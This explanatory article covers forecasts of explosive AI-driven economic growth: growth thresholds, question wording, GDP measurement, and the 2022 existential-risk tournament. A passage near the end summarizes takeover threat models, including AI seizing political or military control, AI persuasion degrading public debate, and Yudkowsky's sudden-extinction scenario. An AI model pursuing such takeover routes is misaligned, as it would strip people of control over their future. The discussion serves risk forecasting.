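# Forecasts of explosive economic growth in tournaments, on Metaculus and in prediction markets

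## What explosive growth means and who forecasts it

Explosive economic growth is yearly growth of real output far above anything on record. Forecasters usually set the threshold at 15 or 30 percent a year, for the world or for a large economy such as the United States. Ordinary growth is about 3 percent in both cases. The idea comes from economic history and growth theory, and most people who take it seriously expect advanced AI to be the cause. Since 2022, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts), economists, AI experts, users of forecasting websites, market traders and a few public bettors have put probabilities on it.

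### Output and its growth rate

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. Gross world product (GWP) is the total for all countries. Tom Davidson, who studied explosive growth for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, points out that GWP also equals the number of people in the world times their average income, because money spent on goods and services becomes somebody's income. GWP can therefore double because there are twice as many people or because their average income doubles.

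Statisticians calculate "real" output by valuing every year's production at the prices of one fixed year, which removes the effect of inflation. In 1973, world output rose 22 percent in current dollars but 6.4 percent at constant prices, according to Worldometer's *Global Real GDP*, which restates World Bank data. A question about 15 percent growth that left out the word "real" would have resolved yes that year.

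The growth rate is this year's output divided by last year's, minus one. Because growth compounds, the doubling time is often easier to grasp. At a steady growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is 23 years at 3 percent and a little over two and a half years at 30 percent.

### The historical record

World output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900. Between 1962 and 2023 it grew nearly eightfold, or 3.4 percent a year. The best year in that period was 1964, at 6.6 percent, followed by 1973 and 2021, at just under 6.4 percent. Much of the 2021 growth was a rebound from the pandemic, since output that year was only 3.3 percent above its 2019 level. The International Monetary Fund expects 3.1 percent growth in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Growth of 15 percent in a year would be more than twice the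 1964 rate, and growth of 30 percent would be more than four times that rate.

Single countries have grown faster. The official US series in *Real Gross Domestic Product* (2025), a table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, starts in 1929. Growth calculated from it was 17.7 percent in 1941, 18.9 percent in 1942 and 17.0 percent in 1943, when the country was arming for and fighting the Second World War. No other year in the series exceeds 15 percent. The highest rate since 1951 was 7.2 percent, in 1984, and DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) gives 2.1 percent for 2025. A 15 percent threshold therefore has a precedent in the United States, though an unusual one, but none in the modern world figures.

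China is the usual example of sustained fast growth. The yearly rates in Statistics Times' *GDP Growth of China* (2026) average 10.5 percent for 1991–2000 and 10.6 percent for 2001–2010, and the World Bank puts the average since 1978 at over 9 percent. Economists call this catch-up growth, in which a poor country adopts technology that richer countries already have, something the world as a whole cannot do.

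China's figures also include five single years of growth above 15 percent, but which of them count depends on how a question is worded. Output grew 18.2 percent in 1964, but it had fallen by 27 percent in 1961 and almost 6 percent in 1962, so it was still about a tenth below its 1960 level. Question writers handle such rebounds with a prior-peak rule, which measures growth against the highest earlier level of output. That rule excludes 1964, 1965 and 1969, leaving only 1970 and 1984.

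### Where the thresholds come from

The 20 to 30 percent range comes from Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, who needed a measurable definition of "transformative AI" for a draft report on when such AI might arrive. She started with software that has at least as profound an effect as the Industrial Revolution. By her rough figures, GWP growth rose tenfold over that revolution, from about 0.1 percent a year before 1700 to about 1 percent after 1850. The world economy now grows at 2 to 3 percent a year, so another tenfold acceleration means 20 to 30 percent. The Metaculus user nostramus quotes the passage in a question on the site, and Cotra described growth as going "10x faster" in an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021).

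To meet her definition, AI must be capable of bringing growth to that level if people use it everywhere it would be profitable. AI could do this even if regulation or slow adoption kept measured growth at 5 percent, so the probability of transformative AI in this sense is not the same as the probability of 30 percent growth.

Davidson (2021) popularized the 30 percent threshold in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, which defined explosive growth as GWP growth above 30 percent a year and examined how likely it was by 2100. Cotra had estimated the probability of transformative AI at about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100, and Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave a strong reason to think those figures were too high. He found two trends that suggest different answers. Output per person in the richest economies has grown steadily at roughly 2 percent a year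 for 150 years, while growth in world output has accelerated over the last 10,000 years. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent.

David Roodman, also of Open Philanthropy, extended the second trend with a model fitted to the long-run data. Its median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065. Davidson does not trust that date as it stands, because the model assumes that more output leads to more people, which stopped being true in rich countries around 1880, and implies that growth should already be about 7 percent. In a variant he built and anchored to recent growth, explosive growth begins about 40 years later.

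He also looked at the fullest survey of long-run growth forecasts he could find, in which every expert was at least 90 percent sure that growth in output per person would average below 5 percent a year to 2100. The survey is weak evidence about explosive growth, though, because it didn't ask about it or about tail probabilities, meaning the chances of outcomes far from the expected one. Respondents saw growth data only for the twentieth century and couldn't comment on outcomes they thought less than 10 percent likely.

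Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at "more than 10 percent." He multiplied a probability above 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a probability above one third that explosive growth then follows. The report also gives a higher figure, about 30 percent, in its outline of an appendix on how he chose his probability. The two figures are compatible if the first is a lower bound and the second a best guess, but anyone quoting Davidson should say which one they mean. He also gave at least a 25 percent chance to stagnation, in which the world economy is doubling only every 50 years or so by 2100.

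Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different kind of threshold in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which argues about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. He proposed calling the arrival slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years takes growth of 18.9 percent a year, about the rate the United States reached in its record year, 1942. Even in wartime, the US economy did not double in four years; it grew 78 percent between 1939 and 1943.

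Christiano's test concerns the order of events, so a forecaster can be confident that the slower doubling will come first while doubting that either is near. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) examined estimates of past world output and found only two apparent cases where output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Both were before 3000 BC, and one is uncertain. The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a weakness in the test. If AI is a tiny part of the economy until shortly before it dominates, GDP can jump even though the technology develops gradually.

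The Forecasting Research Institute used the 15 percent threshold in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). This is half of Davidson's threshold and somewhat below the rate needed to double output in four years. A single year of 15 percent growth would be faster than any year in the modern record for the world economy, but it would not meet Cotra's standard of a tenfold acceleration.

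| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Growth over ten years | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times | World average since 1900 |
| 6.6% | 11 years | 1.9 times | Best world year since 1962 (1964) |
| 10.5% | 7 years | 2.7 times | China, average of the 1990s |
| 15% | 5 years | 4 times | XPT threshold |
| 18.9% | 4 years | 5.7 times | US record (1942); Christiano's four-year doubling |
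| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | Davidson's threshold |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times | Christiano's one-year doubling |

### Why growth might accelerate, and the main doubt

The case for such growth rests on AI that can replace human workers. At present, extra machines add less and less to output because people have to operate them. In Davidson's example, the first billion laptops given to the right workers raise output, but after ten billion the next billion hardly matters. If AI could do the workers' jobs, companies could build more labour just as they build more machines, and output could buy more AI workers, who would produce more output. Those workers could also do research, and an idea, unlike a machine, can be used in any number of factories at once. Doubling the machines and workers doubles output, and doubling the stock of ideas as well more than doubles it, so growth speeds up as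 long as new ideas do not become too hard to find. Davidson thinks a similar loop drove the long acceleration before 1880, when new ideas made it possible to feed more people, who then had more ideas. The loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children, and AI workers would restore it. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds that automating many tasks within a short period would make output jump, which would raise growth further.

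The main doubt about explosive growth is that something slow will hold back the rest of the economy. Davidson discusses a model by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which a single essential task that nobody can automate is enough to prevent explosive growth. Candidates for such a bottleneck include regulation, mining and moving materials, physical experiments that take a fixed time, and the time people need to adjust. Adoption has been slow before. Electrifying factories and homes in Britain and the United States took about 70 years, and would have to take seven if it happened ten times as fast. The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a growth explosion in US data up to 2014. He found no movement towards one in five of his seven tests, and in the other two the movement was so slow that the explosion would not come until about 2100. Davidson considered this evidence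 against explosive growth by 2040 but thought it revealed little about the second half of the century. He put the chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30 percent growth at under one half, but admitted that he had spent very little time on the question. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a sceptical reply to Davidson and to Erdil and Besiroglu, accepts their work as thought experiments but finds it "limited methodologically".

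### The four kinds of forecast

Tournaments and panels put the same questions to a chosen group. The XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, brought together superforecasters and specialists in the risks it covered. Later surveys have covered economists and AI experts. Organisers can pay people for taking part and for careful reasoning, but they cannot pay for accuracy about 2100 soon enough to be useful. One substitute is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. It encourages them to think hard, but also to stay close to the opinion they expect from the group.

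Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a probability and change it later. The site combines the entries into a community prediction. It rewards well-calibrated forecasts mainly with points and standing, and some contests offer cash prizes. These rewards are far off for a question that closes decades from now.

Traders in prediction markets profit by being right, or by selling at a better price before the answer is known. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 10 cents suggests a probability of roughly 10 percent. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money. Manifold built its market around play money, so a trader who makes a mistake loses mostly reputation. When real money is tied up in a contract that pays out in 15 years, traders also consider what the same dollars would earn elsewhere, which moves the contract's price away from the probability.

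In a public bet, two named people agree on odds and a deadline. The odds give a break-even probability, the chance of winning at which a bettor would neither gain nor lose money on average. Someone who risks $100 to win $400 breaks even at 20 percent. Accepting the bet suggests that the person thinks the chance is higher than that, but it doesn't show how much higher, and a public bettor may also want to draw attention to an argument.

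The probabilities these methods have produced since 2022 range from about 3 percent by 2100 to more than 40 percent by 2043. Because the higher probability is for the earlier date, the forecasters disagree more than the percentages alone suggest, unless they were answering different questions.

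## How to read the question behind a growth forecast

Barnett (2020), in *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?*, asked Metaculus users about growth in a single year, and in November 2025 their combined forecast was 3.79 percent. The site's combined forecast for the highest growth in any single year of this century was 11.2 percent. The two forecasts are consistent, because the century includes dozens of other years in which growth could be exceptional. Other details of a growth question's wording can matter as much, and most of them are lost when somebody quotes only the number.

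### World or national output, total or per head

Growth of 15 percent is much harder to reach for the world than for the United States, because slower growth elsewhere lowers the world average. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. If it grew by 15 percent while everyone else grew by 3 percent, world output would rise by 6 percent. The United States would have to grow by 51 percent for world growth to reach 15 percent. Anyone who expects AI to transform the leading economies first should therefore give a US question a higher probability than a world question with the same threshold and date.

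A question is even more likely to resolve yes if growth in any one of several countries counts. Manifold's *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030?* covers every country with more than 2 million people and a score above 0.80 on the Human Development Index, a UN measure of income, health and education. It stood at 26 percent in August 2025, with very few traders. The market's description is wrong that no developed country has ever grown at 20 to 30 percent. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved intellectual property there. The words "due to AI" would probably rule out a similar case, but someone would have to decide what caused the growth.

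Measuring output per head usually makes a threshold slightly harder to reach. If the population grows by 0.5 percent, a 15 percent rise in total output is a 14.4 percent rise per head. The difference could become large if statisticians counted AI systems as people. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a wager between the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others. It uses US output per head and specifies that only humans count.

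### One year or an average over many

Suppose an economy grows by 2.5 percent in each of nineteen years and by 15 percent in one. Over the twenty years, output grows by a factor of 1.84, the same as with steady growth of 3.1 percent a year. Even a 30 percent year would raise the average to only 3.7 percent. A forecast of 3 percent average growth is therefore very weak evidence about whether the forecaster expects a spike.

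Averages over shorter periods hide less, but they can still hide a single year of very fast growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists and other groups for average US growth between the start of 2045 and the start of 2050. One year of 15 percent growth and four years of 2.5 percent would average 4.9 percent. The economists' median answer was 2.5 percent. A respondent who saw a one-in-five chance of such a spike could honestly have given that answer, because the survey asked for each person's middle estimate, which a one-in-five chance need not change.

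If growth averages 15 percent over some period, at least one year must have reached 15 percent, because an average cannot be higher than its highest year. This lets readers compare questions about doublings with questions about single years.

| Outcome | Steady yearly growth needed | Requires a 15% year? | Requires a 30% year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output quadruples in 20 years | 7.2% | No | No |
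| Output doubles in 8 years | 9.1% | No | No |
| Output doubles in 4 years | 18.9% | Yes | No |
| Output grows tenfold in 10 years | 25.9% | Yes | No |

One year of 30 percent growth is not enough to double output in four years. If output grows by 3 percent in each of the other three years, the total increase is 42 percent. A forecaster can therefore consistently rate a 30 percent year as more or less likely than a four-year doubling. But the probability of a 15 percent year must be at least as high as that of a four-year doubling by the same date.

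The prices on Manifold fit this arithmetic. Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* is a group of markets with the same wording and different deadlines. In May 2025, traders gave a 25 percent chance of at least one year of such growth before 2035. Manifold's *World GDP grows by an order of magnitude in 10 years?*, which also ends in 2035, stood at 10 percent. A tenfold rise would need either growth of 26 percent a year for a decade or slower growth at first and much faster growth later.

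Even "one year" is ambiguous. Most questions compare calendar years, but the MacAskill and Moll bet compares quarters a year apart, so growth over any four quarters can qualify. Suppose output is flat, rises by 16 percent between the middle of one year and the middle of the next, and is then flat again. The quarterly comparison gives the full 16 percent. The calendar-year comparison gives 2.9 percent in the first year and 11.7 percent in the second, so a calendar-year question with a 15 percent threshold would resolve no.

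### Growth from last year or over the prior peak

Without a prior-peak rule, a full recovery in one year counts as 15 percent growth if it follows a 13 percent fall, and as 30 percent growth if it follows a 23 percent fall. With the rule, an economy that has shrunk by 20 percent would have to grow by 44 percent in a year to reach 15 percent above its old peak.

Manifold's world growth markets require output above 130 percent of the highest level in any earlier year, so recovering to an earlier peak does not count as explosive growth. The MacAskill and Moll bet has a similar rule, comparing each quarter with the highest quarter at least a year before it. Such rules have made little difference for the world as a whole so far, since even the rebound from the pandemic reached only 6.4 percent. They matter more for single countries, and for forecasts to 2100 by people who think a great war or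 an engineered pandemic is a real possibility. Without such a rule, these forecasters' probability of "explosive growth" would include some probability of disaster and recovery.

### Deadline and data source

A later deadline can only raise the probability. In July 2025, Manifold traders gave a 3 percent chance of a year of 30 percent growth before 2027, compared with 25 percent for 2035 and 45 percent for 2043 with otherwise identical wording. When the deadline is close, it matters whether the final year counts. "Before 2043" excludes 2043, while "by 2030" may or may not include 2030. The final year's output also isn't known until the following year, so the rules have to allow time for the statistics to be published.

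Manifold's rules accept figures from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the United Nations or another highly credible institution. One qualifying figure is enough for a yes, so each extra source makes a yes slightly more likely. The rules require an adjustment for inflation but don't specify how to convert currencies. The IMF's headline figure for world growth weights countries at purchasing power parity, the exchange rates at which the same goods cost the same everywhere. The World Bank's main series uses market rates.

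Parity rates give poorer countries more weight and reduce the US share of world output to about 15 percent. The American boom described above would then raise world growth to 4.8 percent instead of 6. In a fast but uneven takeoff, the two institutions could publish figures on opposite sides of a threshold.

Agencies also revise their estimates, sometimes for years. Manifold's *Global GDP growth rate below 2.5% in 2025* therefore names the publication that settles it, the first IMF World Economic Outlook of 2026 to report the figure. The MacAskill and Moll bet settles on the first official release that shows enough growth, except that the bettors wait for the third estimate if the figure is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, and revisions made after the bet settles don't change the result.

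### Conditional forecasts

Some probabilities assume that advanced AI has arrived. In October 2025, the Metaculus forecast gave a 58 percent chance that world GDP would grow by 30 percent or more in at least one of the 15 years after human-level AI is developed (*If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, 2020). An ordinary forecast also depends on the chance that human-level AI arrives. Someone who puts that chance at 70 percent gets 0.7 × 0.58, or about 41 percent, plus whatever chance they give to such growth happening without human-level AI. The 15 years start when the AI appears, so the forecast has no fixed deadline.

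Karger and colleagues asked economists for both unconditional and conditional forecasts. For the late 2040s, the economists expected US growth of 2.5 percent overall, but 3.5 percent if AI progressed rapidly by 2030. On average, they gave that scenario a 14 percent chance. It would be a mistake to quote the 3.5 percent as what economists expect, because it applies only to that scenario.

Questions about the order of events contain a similar hidden condition. Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) uses Paul Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which is whether output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year doubling. The forecast stood at 57 percent in April 2025. A separate Metaculus forecast, for a four-year doubling at any time before 2050, was 43 percent that October. If output doubled in a single year after decades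 of ordinary growth, the second question would resolve yes and the first would resolve no.

### Who settles disputes

Someone has to judge how a question resolves, and that person may have an interest in the result. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the rules for the Manifold market, has a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan on the same event, and he reserves the right to exclude figures he finds unreliable. The parties to the MacAskill and Moll bet have agreed to use a neutral arbiter but have not yet chosen one. Karger and colleagues asked respondents which AI scenario a panel of experts would pick at the end of 2030, so an answer combines a view of the technology with a guess about the panel.

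Discretion in resolving a question matters little when growth is 3 percent or 40 percent, but a great deal when the rules include phrases such as "due to AI" or when the official series has changed drastically.

Differences in wording don't explain every gap between forecasts. Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* uses the same 130 percent threshold and 2043 deadline as Manifold's market. In December 2024, 37 Metaculus forecasters gave Caplan an 85 percent chance of winning, which implies a 15 percent chance of growth that Manifold traders have put at 45 percent. The forecasts differ because different people made them, at different times and with different incentives.

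### What official output can miss

Even perfectly written rules depend on real GDP, and real GDP is a stranger quantity than it looks. Statisticians cannot add tonnes of wheat to hours of legal advice, so they average the growth rates of different goods, weighting each by its share of spending:

growth of output = Σ (share of spending × growth in quantity)

If a good makes up 20 percent of spending and its quantity rises by 1 percent, that increase adds 0.2 percent to output. The United States uses a chain-weighted index, in which statisticians keep updating the spending shares as people change what they buy. When something becomes abundant and cheap, people often spend a smaller share of their income on it, so its growth then adds less to output.

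Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, describes two economies in which people become better off but measured growth doesn't rise. The first produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1 percent a year. People already have plenty to eat, so they spend a growing share of their money on music. Measured growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent, although everybody has as much food as before and music as well. In the second, more extreme model, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but by then people are spending their money on newer goods that are still scarce, and measured growth never changes.

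Fixing the weights at an early date would not solve the problem. Trammell observes that if the oceans turned into orange juice, such an index would show a huge boom.

He built these examples to make a point, and they depend on new goods growing more slowly than old ones. In his central case for a fully automated economy, the opposite happens, and robots that build more robots push measured growth to millions of times today's rate. But his forecast shows how much the index matters. He thinks machines will probably automate everything people do, yet he gives a 50 percent chance that real GDP growth never rises above about ten times its present rate. With growth now at about 3 percent, that limit is about 30 percent, roughly the level that Davidson called explosive.

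The same limit is easy to calculate with a fixed shopping basket. Suppose AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper, while the other half keeps its price and total spending stays the same. The old basket now costs 55 percent of what it did, so output measured with that basket rises by 82 percent. If the first half became 10,000 times cheaper instead, output would rise by just under 100 percent, which is the limit as long as the other half keeps its price.

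Falling prices already make AI hard to measure. *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (Conversable Economist, 2026) explains that statistical agencies compare prices at constant quality using "hedonic" adjustment, which treats a product as a bundle of characteristics. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) adjusted for AI's quality far more aggressively than any agency does. They estimated that US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, about 144 percent a year. The price of using a model of a given ability fell by about 94 percent a year. Combining these spending and price trends with progress in training methods, they found that the quality-adjusted output of AI grew by more than 2,000 percent a year.

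Very little of that reaches GDP. Businesses sell most AI output to other businesses as an intermediate good, and national accounts leave out such sales to avoid counting them twice. AI shows up only through the final products it helps to make, and free services may not show up at all. Korinek and McKelvey calculated that if all the quality gains passed straight into final output, US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They present this as an upper bound because good scores on AI benchmarks don't necessarily make anyone's work more valuable. Even that would put 2025 growth at about 6 percent, well below every threshold for explosive growth.

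They also accept earlier findings that the mismeasurement of computers and the internet was real but small. They are concerned about future mismeasurement, because better chips and free websites affected the economy only through human workers and human attention, and AI that replaces workers would not have that constraint.

An economy transformed by AI could produce a great deal that no human buys. If AI systems mostly supplied services to other AI systems, most of that activity would be subtracted from GDP as intermediate inputs. New robots, data centres and trained models would count because they are investment. GDP could therefore grow explosively without households consuming more, or grow at an ordinary rate while AI systems did an enormous amount of work for one another. Korinek and McKelvey propose a separate "AI GDP", which treats the AI sector as a separate economy that trades with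 the human one. By that measure, the sector was worth about $250 billion in 2025, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines.

### Whether growth is the right yardstick for AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, argued in 2020 that world output is a poor guide to when advanced AI will arrive and how suddenly. He wanted to know the date of the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Growth lags behind AI's ability to speed it up, because companies first have to design products, build factories and overcome established competitors. Taking political or military control may need different abilities and may take less time.

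Cost could widen the gap between the two dates. Automating most jobs requires AI that is cheaper than workers, but a political faction could still find it worthwhile to run a single system that cost a million dollars a day. Rival powers might also keep their best systems off the market, or AI persuasion might damage public debate so badly that nobody could agree on safety measures. Kokotajlo argued that there are many such routes and that nothing ties their timing to GDP. He did not claim that any of them was likely by itself.

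Kokotajlo's historical example was European conquest. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not really take off until about 1850. One reader objected that the acceleration was already visible by 1700. Britain's population had grown by 0.39 percent a year between 1500 and 1700, against 0.14 percent over the previous five centuries, and the growth rate of the world's population had doubled. Kokotajlo accepted that growth in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world growth, which is one reason to prefer a US question to a global one. He maintained that the decisive events could still come before growth accelerated.

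Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes him as mainly expecting ordinary growth of about 5 percent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". The paper plots this as world output following its usual trend until 2031, when it drops abruptly to zero.

Yudkowsky argues that regulation and slow adoption keep GDP growth on trend. An AI that designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would hardly speed up vaccination, because design is no longer the slow part. In his view, only an AI powerful enough to ignore such obstacles would break the trend, and it would do more than double the economy. Christiano expects weaker systems to be very profitable years earlier, so he expects some warning from faster growth.

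A low probability of explosive growth does not, by itself, mean that the forecaster expects AI to matter little. On a question about 15 percent growth by 2030, Yudkowsky would give much the same answer as an economist who expects AI to add a tenth of a percentage point a year. Some respondents to Karger and colleagues tried to use low growth estimates to express that AI could matter a great deal. One superforecaster, who put the chance of human extinction at 40 percent if artificial general intelligence is developed, entered growth of −100 percent as the 10th percentile but also expected unprecedented growth if AI progressed rapidly. Readers can't see such an answer in a published median, and on a yes-or-no question the chance of extinction is counted as part of the probability of no.

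The best reply to these objections is that growth can at least be measured. Kokotajlo would rather judge a takeoff by signs such as whether smaller AI failures give warning first, how many projects are near the front, and how strange the world has become, but he conceded that this list could not serve as precise resolution criteria. People who disagree about almost everything else can accept the same official GDP series, as Moll and MacAskill did.

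It would also be hard to fake, because an invented 15 percent rise in US output would mean more than $4 trillion of production that had to agree with tax receipts, payrolls and company accounts. Ireland's 2015 figures are a reason to be wary of growth figures from small countries with large multinationals, but a much weaker reason to doubt those for the United States or the world. Growth of 15 percent over the prior peak would be strong evidence that something extraordinary had happened, while growth of 3 percent would not rule out either Yudkowsky's fears or Trammell's abundance of new goods.

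### A checklist

1. Is it the output of the world, one country or any of several countries, and is it total or per head?
2. Does a single year count, or only an average? For an average, work out how far one exceptional year would move it.
3. Does growth start from the previous year or from the highest earlier level?
4. What is the last year that counts, and when did people make the forecast?
5. Which agency's figures apply, at which exchange rates, and before or after revisions?
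6. Does the probability assume that advanced AI has arrived? If so, how likely does the forecaster think that is?
7. Who settles a dispute, and do they have a stake in the answer?
8. What would someone answer who expected a catastrophe before any boom?

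## The 2022 tournament question on growth above 15 percent

Superforecasters in the XPT gave the lowest of the well-known forecasts, a probability of about 3 percent that growth would exceed 15 percent by 2100. Experts in the same tournament gave much higher probabilities, but few answered the growth question, and their median fell by almost half when the organisers repeated the question in a survey with more respondents. The experts also contradicted themselves when the survey described the same event as "transformative AI".

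### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute wanted systematic estimates of the chance that AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change would kill a large part of humanity. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed Karger, an economist who helped organise the tournament and later led the survey of economists described above. Karger recalled that many people had been relying on a table of the philosopher Toby Ord's personal estimates in his book *The Precipice*.

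The 169 participants in the tournament were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters had done well in earlier contests on questions such as foreign elections or the price of gold, mostly with horizons of a year or two. The experts came from universities, companies and think tanks. About 500 people applied, and research assistants judged who counted as an expert. Karger calls the result a convenience sample, because it consists of people willing to spend four months on forecasting. Some had ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, and they were younger than people usually expect experts to be. He thought selection could have worked in both directions. The most worried experts may have been too busy to take part, and three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks were too small to be interesting.

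Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts, and revised their answers. In the third stage the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with one another. In the last stage each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their forecasts in writing throughout, producing more than five million words, and won cash prizes if their teammates voted their comments the most useful. The organisers also set money aside to reward accuracy on short-range questions in 2024 and 2030.

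These arguments changed few minds. The AI experts' forecast of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 fell from 6 percent to 3 percent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 percent to 0.38 percent, but Karger thought persuasion was "largely a wash" overall. Nobody knows whether the two groups moved closer on growth. All participants had to answer the questions about the main risks, but each got only a random selection of 45 others. The growth question seems to have been in that pool, where too few people gave both an early and a late forecast to measure any change, and the published growth figures are final forecasts.

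### Reciprocal scoring

For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, a method that Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had tested the year before. In its basic form it works like this:

1. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two teams that cannot see each other's answers.
2. Each person predicts the median forecast of the other team.
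3. When everyone has answered, the organiser measures how far each prediction was from the other team's actual median.
4. The prize falls with the square of that distance, so a forecaster who misses by twice as much gets a quarter of the money.

The organiser can pay out within days. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) traces the idea to John Maynard Keynes's imaginary beauty contest, won by whoever best guesses which faces everyone else will choose. The paper calls such measures a "silver standard" because predicting opinions is a weaker test than predicting events.

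Rewarding forecasters for guessing what others will say can lead them to the accurate answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues explain how with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can enter zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win money only if all three enter the same number. Any of the three numbers could be a stable outcome, because once everybody has settled on it, nobody gains by changing alone. But if Anna always does the serious modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group does, they can win only by doing it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, the choice people converge on when they have to coordinate without talking.

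The argument also assumes that everyone who works hard on a question expects others who do the same to reach the same answer. That is a strong assumption for explosive growth, since two groups that had spent months in the same tournament ended up with median forecasts of about 3 and 19 percent.

A study that Karger described gives the method some support. In it, 1,500 members of the public answered questions that would soon resolve. One third gave their opinions unpaid, one third earned money for accuracy, and one third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid one. Superforecasters' opinions were a good target because superforecasters are good at short-range questions. It is unclear whether they are also a good target for a question about 2100, like the one in the XPT.

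Reciprocal scoring can also favour conventional answers. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25 percent chance of 15 percent growth, but expects the other team's median to be 3 percent. If she enters 25, she expects to miss by 22 points, so she should enter 3 whatever she believes. Even if a tenth of the other team thought explosive growth was almost certain, their answers would hardly move the median.

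Karger, Monrad and colleagues recognised the problem, but replied that people with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another, and that private information spreads quickly in large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 percent chance of finding some obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 percent, so a forecaster who has read the article can safely use it. This reasoning works for facts but is less convincing for arguments. Anyone in the tournament could have read Davidson's report on explosive growth, but to move the median, it would have had to persuade about half of the team.

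The effect on the published growth figures is probably small, though. On the long-range risk questions, participants gave their own belief and predicted what superforecasters and experts would say. Only the two predictions earned money for accuracy, and the tournament report mainly uses people's own beliefs. A participant who expected everyone else to say 3 percent was therefore free to enter 25 percent as her own belief, although having just spent months thinking about what the others believed may have influenced her answer.

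The scores can mislead more directly if readers use them to decide whom to trust. In a post on the tournament's AI risk forecasts, Hadshar found that people with high reciprocal scores gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. The median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among all AI experts and 0.24 percent among the best-scoring fifth of them, only five people. This doesn't show that better forecasters were less worried, because superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters and were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Many superforecasters know one another and have discussed forecasts for years, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the group.

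### The growth question and the answers

The question asked whether, by 2100, the world's total real GDP in a year would "ever exceed 115% of the highest GDP reported in any full prior year". A single such year was enough, and recovery from a slump did not count. The question did not mention AI or assume that advanced AI would arrive.

Rose Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives medians from the tournament and from a follow-up survey that participants completed between November 2022 and February 2023. The superforecasters' median in the tournament was 2.75 percent, and the median for all experts, including specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics, was 19 percent. The table shows the tournament answers of people who also took the survey, with the number of respondents in brackets.

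| Group | 15% year by 2100, tournament | 15% year by 2100, survey | "Transformative AI" by 2070, survey | AGI by 2070, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34) | 3% (78) | 3.8% (78) | 13% (78) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10) | 10% (58) | 16% (58) | 25% (59) |
| AI domain experts | 25% (5) | 5% (23) | 15% (23) | 20% (23) |

More than twice as many superforecasters answered in the survey as in the tournament, without payment or discussion, and their median was nearly the same. The tournament's rewards or team debates are therefore unlikely to have produced the low number.

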